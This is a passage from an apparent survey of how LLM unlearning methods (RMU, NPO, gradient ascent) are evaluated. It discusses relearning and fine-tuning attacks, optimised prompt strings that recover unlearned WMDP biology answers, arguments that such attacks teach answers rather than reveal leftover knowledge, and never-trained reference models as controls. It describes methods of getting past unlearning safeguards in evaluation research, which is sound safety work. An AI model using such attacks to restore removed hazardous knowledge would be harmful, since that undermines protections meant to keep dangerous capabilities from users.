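Before mixing, NPO looks like the worst of the four methods at forgetting. After mixing, it is almost level with the best, while gradient ascent falls from a tie for first to last. Gradient ascent had wiped out everything, and once the mixture could reproduce the retained data again, it could also reproduce most of the forgotten data.

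Three of the mixtures kept only 86–87% of the original score on retained data, while gradient ascent kept 94%, so part of its disadvantage comes from a stricter setting. Its gap of about 0.6 to the two best methods is probably too large for that to explain. RMU's total loss of retained data is odd because it preserves utility well in most other comparisons. Its settings here may have been unsuitable. The order also varied with the amount of data to forget. GradDiff ranked first of six methods for forgetting 2 or 20 authors, but third for forgetting 10.

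Dorna and colleagues object that this procedure relies on extraction strength alone and so does not penalise a model for forgetting too much or for writing gibberish about the forgotten subject. An evaluator testing robustness would also have to attack the mixture itself, because it contains part of the original weights and results for the unmixed model might not apply to it. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* instead matches models on their accuracy before the attack.

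### When the attack adds information

*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, by Feng, Xu and colleagues, questions whether post-attack scores measure leftover knowledge at all. It argues mainly that attacks can teach the model the answers and that whether a method is judged successful depends on the task.

Feng and colleagues used a multiple-choice version of TOFU with ten questions about each of its 200 invented authors. They trained Phi-1.5, a model older than TOFU, on 100 to 500 of these questions, and its accuracy on questions about the other authors rose significantly. TOFU's authors resemble one another, so a model that seems to recover after a fine-tuning attack with the retain set may have learned something new rather than regained what it had unlearned.

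For prompt attacks, Feng and colleagues count bits. A string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry

$$100\times\log_2 32{,}000\approx 1{,}500\ \text{bits}$$

Specifying one of four options takes 2 bits, so encoding the correct answers to 55% of about 1,300 WMDP questions takes about 1,430 bits. The string that Łucki and colleagues optimised against RMU could in principle have encoded all the answers it recovered.

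This argument shows only what a string could hold. Łucki and colleagues optimised their string on six questions, whose answers amount to 12 bits. The search had no direct access to the other answers, so it could hardly have written them into the string unless a model it used still contained them. They could have come from the original model, which has all the knowledge, because the attack also pulls the unlearned model's activations towards the original's.

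To support their argument, Feng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the WMDP biology test until it had memorised the answers. They then used seven questions to optimise a string on that model, and put the string in front of the questions given to the original model. The original model's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%, so a string can raise the score of a model that has not undergone unlearning. But unlike the attack on RMU, the search used a model that had memorised the whole test, and some of the gain may come from better use of knowledge the original model already had.

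The argument about tasks has stronger support. When Feng and colleagues attacked RMU, the model got 53.9% of the WMDP biology questions right if they scored the letter it found most probable, but only 26.3% if they scored the answers it wrote. Similarly, fine-tuning attacks restored accuracy to its original level when the score depended on the letter, but not when it depended on the average probability of each answer's text, and this was especially true for NPO.

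A third test searched for the shortest string that makes a model give the right answer to each question. These are the results for Zephyr-7B on biology:

| What counts as success | RMU | NPO |
|---|---|---|
| Right letter beats the other three | Slightly harder than for the original model | Slightly harder |
| Right letter beats every other token | Much harder | Much harder |
| Model writes the right answer | Harder | Easier |

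By the last measure, NPO did worse than no unlearning, but the paper's other summary of the same task shows an improvement. It divides the length of the answer by the length of the shortest string that produces it, so a high ratio means that a relatively short string is enough to get the answer. The median ratio was 2.50 for the original model, 1.58 for NPO and 1.25 for RMU. RMU did better than NPO on both summaries. When Fan and colleagues tested written answers without an attack, NPO did better than RMU, though on a different base model. Switching to written answers therefore doesn't consistently help either method.

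The format of the attack data can also bias a comparison. Feng and colleagues used an NPO model unlearned on multiple-choice questions and an RMU model unlearned on research papers. Each tended to relearn from fewer examples when the attack data had the same format as the unlearning data. Attacking both models with multiple-choice questions is therefore a harder test for the NPO model than for the RMU model.

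Feng and colleagues recommend that evaluators limit and report how much information an attack can add, and test each model in several answer formats. They tested few methods, and only on academic benchmarks, but that is enough to show the problems exist.

### A never-trained model as a control

An attack that adds information is still useful if the evaluator also runs it on a reference model that never had the knowledge. Any gain in the reference model must come from new learning, so a higher score from the unlearned model suggests that it had kept some of the knowledge. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* describes the ideal case, in which harmless text brings the answers back in an unlearned model without teaching them to a retrained one.

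Without this control, recovery can be misleading. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) made image classifiers forget one of ten classes and then attacked them. On average over the ten classes, accuracy on the forgotten class rose from zero to 33% for a model retrained without that class, 32% for one unlearned by fine-tuning, and 23% for one unlearned with Negative Gradient+. Ranked by recovery, the retrained model would be the least robust of the three, even though it had no knowledge of the class to recover.

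*UNO* (2025) ran a similar comparison on image generators. On photographs of faces, every unlearned model relearned more than the retrained reference, which suggests leftover knowledge. Every one relearned less than the reference on handwritten digits. This result is harder to interpret, because a model that learns more slowly than one with no knowledge may have become resistant to training on that class or may just be damaged. The relearning figures for faces come from a single run, so small differences between methods mean little.

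Subtracting the reference's score cannot change the order of the methods under a single attack, because the evaluator subtracts the same number from each method's score. It can change the order when the ranking depends on several attacks. In this invented example, the reference learns a good deal from relearning text and almost nothing from unrelated fine-tuning. The scores are percent accuracy on a four-choice test.

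| Model | Relearning | Unrelated fine-tuning | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method J | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| Method K | 46 | 44 | 46 |
| Never-trained reference | 45 | 27 | – |
| J minus reference | 5 | 13 | 13 |
| K minus reference | 1 | 17 | 17 |

Method K has the better worst-case score, but method J keeps less of the forgotten knowledge when measured by the worst-case difference from the reference. That difference is the better guide to whether a method removed the knowledge, though the scores better reflect what an attacker ends up with.

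A suitable reference exists for TOFU and MUSE, where the knowledge came from a short fine-tuning stage, and for small image models, which take little compute to retrain. For knowledge from pre-training, Shankar and colleagues call retraining computationally infeasible. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* come close to a suitable reference because their developers also trained unfiltered versions, but few evaluators have the resources to train such a pair. The control is therefore easiest to get for facts added by fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger found that some methods remove such facts far better than knowledge from pre-training.

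Evaluators without a reference can at least keep the test answers out of the attack. Deeb and Roger did this by testing on held-out facts. *BLUR* (2025) does it less strictly. It uses relearning texts at three levels of relevance to the forgotten subject, none of which contains the answers to the test questions.

Evaluators can also check whether a model resists relearning only because it has collapsed. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) ran a relearning attack on eleven Llama-3.1-8B models unlearned on WMDP. RMU recovered 27 points of accuracy, averaged over biology and cybersecurity. Models that unlearning had barely changed recovered almost nothing because they had lost almost nothing. Models whose general abilities had collapsed also recovered little. Ranking by low recovery would put both groups ahead of RMU. To distinguish these cases, the paper measures how far unlearning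 changed a model's internal structure for the forgotten subject and, separately, for general concepts. A large change for general concepts indicates collapse. Models with larger changes for the forgotten subject tended to recover more accuracy (rank correlation 0.65).
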